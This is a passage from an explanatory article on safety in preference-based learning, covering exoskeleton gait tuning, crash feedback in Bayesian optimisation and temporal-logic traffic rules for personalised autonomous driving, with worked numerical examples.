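where g is the logistic function and c measures how inconsistently the wearer uses the labels. The outermost thresholds, b₀ and b₄, are minus and plus infinity. If the three thresholds are 0, 1 and 2 and c is 0.5, a gait with a value of 0.5 gets the label "very bad" 27% of the time, "bad" 46%, "neutral" 22% and "good" 5%.

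A choice among four labels can give up to two bits of information, while a comparison gives at most one. But the researchers expect labels to be noisier, because a wearer has to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently.

For each trial, the algorithm draws 500 gaits at random from the library, which keeps the calculation manageable. It keeps a gait only if

m + λ · s > b₁

where m is the gait's estimated value, s is the standard deviation of that estimate, and λ sets how cautious the search is. From the gaits that remain, it picks the one whose label and comparison should together provide the most information. The wearer walks with it, labels it and, if they can, compares it with the previous gait.

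Suppose b₁ is 0 and a gait has an estimated value of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With λ = 0.45, the left side is 0.07, so the gait stays in the search although it is probably very bad according to the model. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.2, the left side falls to −0.11 and the gait drops out. With λ = −0.45, the gait would have dropped out at once.

With λ = 0.45, the rule lets the algorithm try a gait that has up to a 67% chance of being very bad, according to the model. With λ = −0.45, the limit is 33%, and lowering it to 1% would take a λ of about −2.3. Methods for safe exploration use cautious rules of this kind because they treat an unsafe trial as a catastrophe. The ROIAL paper describes such methods as too conservative for its setting, where an occasional bad trial is "tolerable".

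In tests on 50 artificial value functions with three settings each, lower values of λ led to fewer trials in the region of avoidance. With λ = −0.45, the model predicted comparisons within the region of interest about as well as with no restriction, and predicted labels slightly better.

For the trials on people, however, the researchers used the more permissive λ of 0.45. Three non-disabled people walked in Atalante with gaits from a library of 1,750, which varied in step length, step duration and how far the pelvis tilted sideways and forwards. After 30 trials, each person labelled ten more gaits without knowing that the learning had ended. Most of the model's predictions were within one category of the person's label.

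That standard is lenient, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it whenever the true label was not "very bad". The final trials also left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so they do not show how often the wearers encountered such gaits during the 30 learning trials.

All three wearers strongly disliked the gaits with the least pelvis tilt in either direction, but they disagreed about step length and duration. If a larger group also disliked those gaits, engineers could remove them from the library so that later wearers would not have to try them.

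### When a bad trial is tolerable

The researchers can reasonably tolerate bad trials because Atalante's library already excludes unstable gaits, so a very bad gait should mean a short, unpleasant walk and not a fall. The labels mainly protect comfort. They could not also prevent injury, because ROIAL picks the first gait at random and has to learn from some bad trials which other gaits to avoid.

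Users' ratings are a weaker safeguard for people with paralysis. Someone with little feeling in their legs may call a gait "good" while it strains a joint or causes a pressure sore.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) proposes a simpler way to learn from bad trials. The user reports a "crash", which can be a physical failure or a result they strongly dislike. The algorithm then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every acceptable one, so ten acceptable trials and two crashes produce 20 comparisons. These push the search away from settings similar to those that crashed. In tests on artificial functions, this method reduced crashes by 63%.

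Menn and colleagues also used the method to tune three kinds of robot, including a quadcopter that performs backflips, but no wearable devices. They do not guarantee safety, and they define a crash as something the system can recover from. That definition covers a quadcopter landing upside down, but it may not cover a fall that breaks a wearer's hip. Safe Bayesian optimisation aims to keep every trial within a limit with high probability. It needs a measure of how close each trial comes to the limit, and it assumes that this measure does not change too abruptly between similar settings.

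### Rules that answers cannot outweigh

Some drivers like to roll through stop signs, and a car that learned only from their answers could learn to do the same. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) therefore write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time. The passenger's answers change only the weights inside a rule.

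In a later study, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a simple rule for a pedestrian crossing: always stay at least two metres from the pedestrian, and come to a stop. They added comfort limits that any reasonable drive would meet, such as an acceleration of at most 10 m/s², to give the weights more room to express taste. A simplified version of the score, without the stop, is

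score = min[ w₁ · (smallest distance − 2), w₂ · (10 − highest acceleration) ]

Suppose drive A comes within five metres of the pedestrian and accelerates at up to 8 m/s², which gives it margins of 3 for distance and 2 for acceleration. Drive B comes within three metres but accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², so its margins are 1 and 7. Each drive's score is its lowest weighted margin. With both weights at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the acceleration weight, w₂, falls to 0.3, A scores 0.6 and B still scores 1, so B now ranks higher. Reducing a weight can therefore make that part of the rule count for more.

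Drive C is very smooth but comes within 1.5 metres of the pedestrian. Its distance margin is −0.5, which stays negative when multiplied by any positive weight, so C ranks below A and B whatever the passenger answers. If the passenger keeps choosing C, the method finds weights that match as many of the other answers as possible. Stopping has no useful margin because a car is either stopped or not, so the researchers treat it as a yes-or-no condition.

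In the 2023 study, eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives for a stop sign and 50 for a pedestrian crossing. All the drives followed the rules. The method correctly predicted 77.0% of new answers for the stop sign and 91.4% for the crossing, slightly more than two standard learners did. The researchers then used one participant's answers to test how the learners ranked drives that broke a rule. In each of 100 new pairs, one drive obeyed the stop-sign rule and the other broke it. The standard learners chose the drive that obeyed the rule in only 40% and 31% of pairs. These figures rose to 87% and 100% after the researchers added 50 such pairs to the training data.

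The new method chose the lawful drive every time, but its mathematics guarantees this, so the standard learners' results are more informative. Those learners did badly when they had seen only lawful driving, because nothing in their data distinguished running a stop sign from other changes in speed.

Fifty comparisons could overwhelm participants, so the later study chose each question by information gain and asked at most 12. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 drives for the crossing and 17 for an overtaking manoeuvre. All 34 drives followed the rules, so no question showed a violation. Eleven people watched the drives from the driver's seat of a simulator with its motion switched off. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to further questions, or 86% when the model was confident. The further questions compared the model's highest-ranked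 drive with its lowest-ranked drive, a middle-ranked one and a random one, so they tested whether the model could tell good drives from poor ones but barely tested whether it had found the best one.

The guarantee covers only the ranking of drives. It does not cover errors such as a sensor misjudging the distance to the pedestrian or the car failing to follow the chosen path. One participant's fourth-favourite drive obeyed the rule, but violated it after a small random disturbance was added to the recording, so a real car would need a wider margin than the rule states.

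The rule can also be incomplete. As written, it would allow a car to pass 2.1 metres from the pedestrian at speed and stop afterwards. The experts who write the formulas therefore have the same responsibility as the engineers who set an exoskeleton's limits.

Both driving studies left connecting the learned formula to a car's controller for later work. The project's web page, *Safe Preference Learning*, lists a 2024 paper on building such controllers from human feedback. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) used learned weights to plan a simulated robot's path around a forbidden area. Reversing just one of the five answers changed the path. They say a main limitation is that the method needs experts who can write the formulas.

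### A last check from outside

A separate program or a human can stop a dangerous action that the limits and rules have missed, but only if the danger becomes apparent early enough and a safe alternative still exists. These conditions did not always hold for the safety supervisor of Mo and colleagues. A human supervisor also needs time to react. In one second, a car can travel 25 metres, while someone on a treadmill at 1.2 m/s takes about two steps.

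Interventions can also mislead the learner. If a supervisor brakes hard and the passenger dislikes the ride, the learner may attribute that dislike to the driving style it was testing. It should record the intervention and evaluate that part of the drive separately.

### Why exoskeletons reached people first

A learner's bad choice can do more harm in a car than in an exoskeleton. A 1,500 kg car at 25 m/s has about 470,000 joules of kinetic energy, while an 80 kg person walking at 1.2 m/s has about 58. A car can kill someone within seconds, and it can harm people in other vehicles who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. An exoskeleton trial mainly puts a consenting volunteer at risk. A fall can still cause a serious injury, but researchers can limit the force, choose a slow speed and end a trial within a few steps.

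The two fields also differ in how much researchers can learn from simulation. A driving simulator can show a passenger how close the car comes to a lorry, so driving researchers can learn some preferences without a road test, although a fixed seat cannot reproduce the braking. Exoskeleton researchers need people to wear the device to learn anything about preference, because a video cannot convey how a push at the hip feels.

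Some driving research has used real cars, including the closed-site tests by Cui and colleagues. Most volunteers in the exoskeleton studies were healthy adults, so researchers have not solved the problem of keeping trials safe for the people most at risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*). If each user's device learns its own control policy, the manufacturer has a new policy to validate for every user.

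Their alternative is to collect "good" and "bad" labels from many users in advance, group users with similar preferences and train one policy per group. A manufacturer could then test five policies, for example, instead of thousands. Users would also avoid the early exploration that Kim and colleagues warn can expose them to unsafe behaviour. But a user whose preferences fit none of the groups would get a policy that suits them poorly, and the device would not keep learning from that person. The researchers have tested the approach only on simulated walking and running robots.
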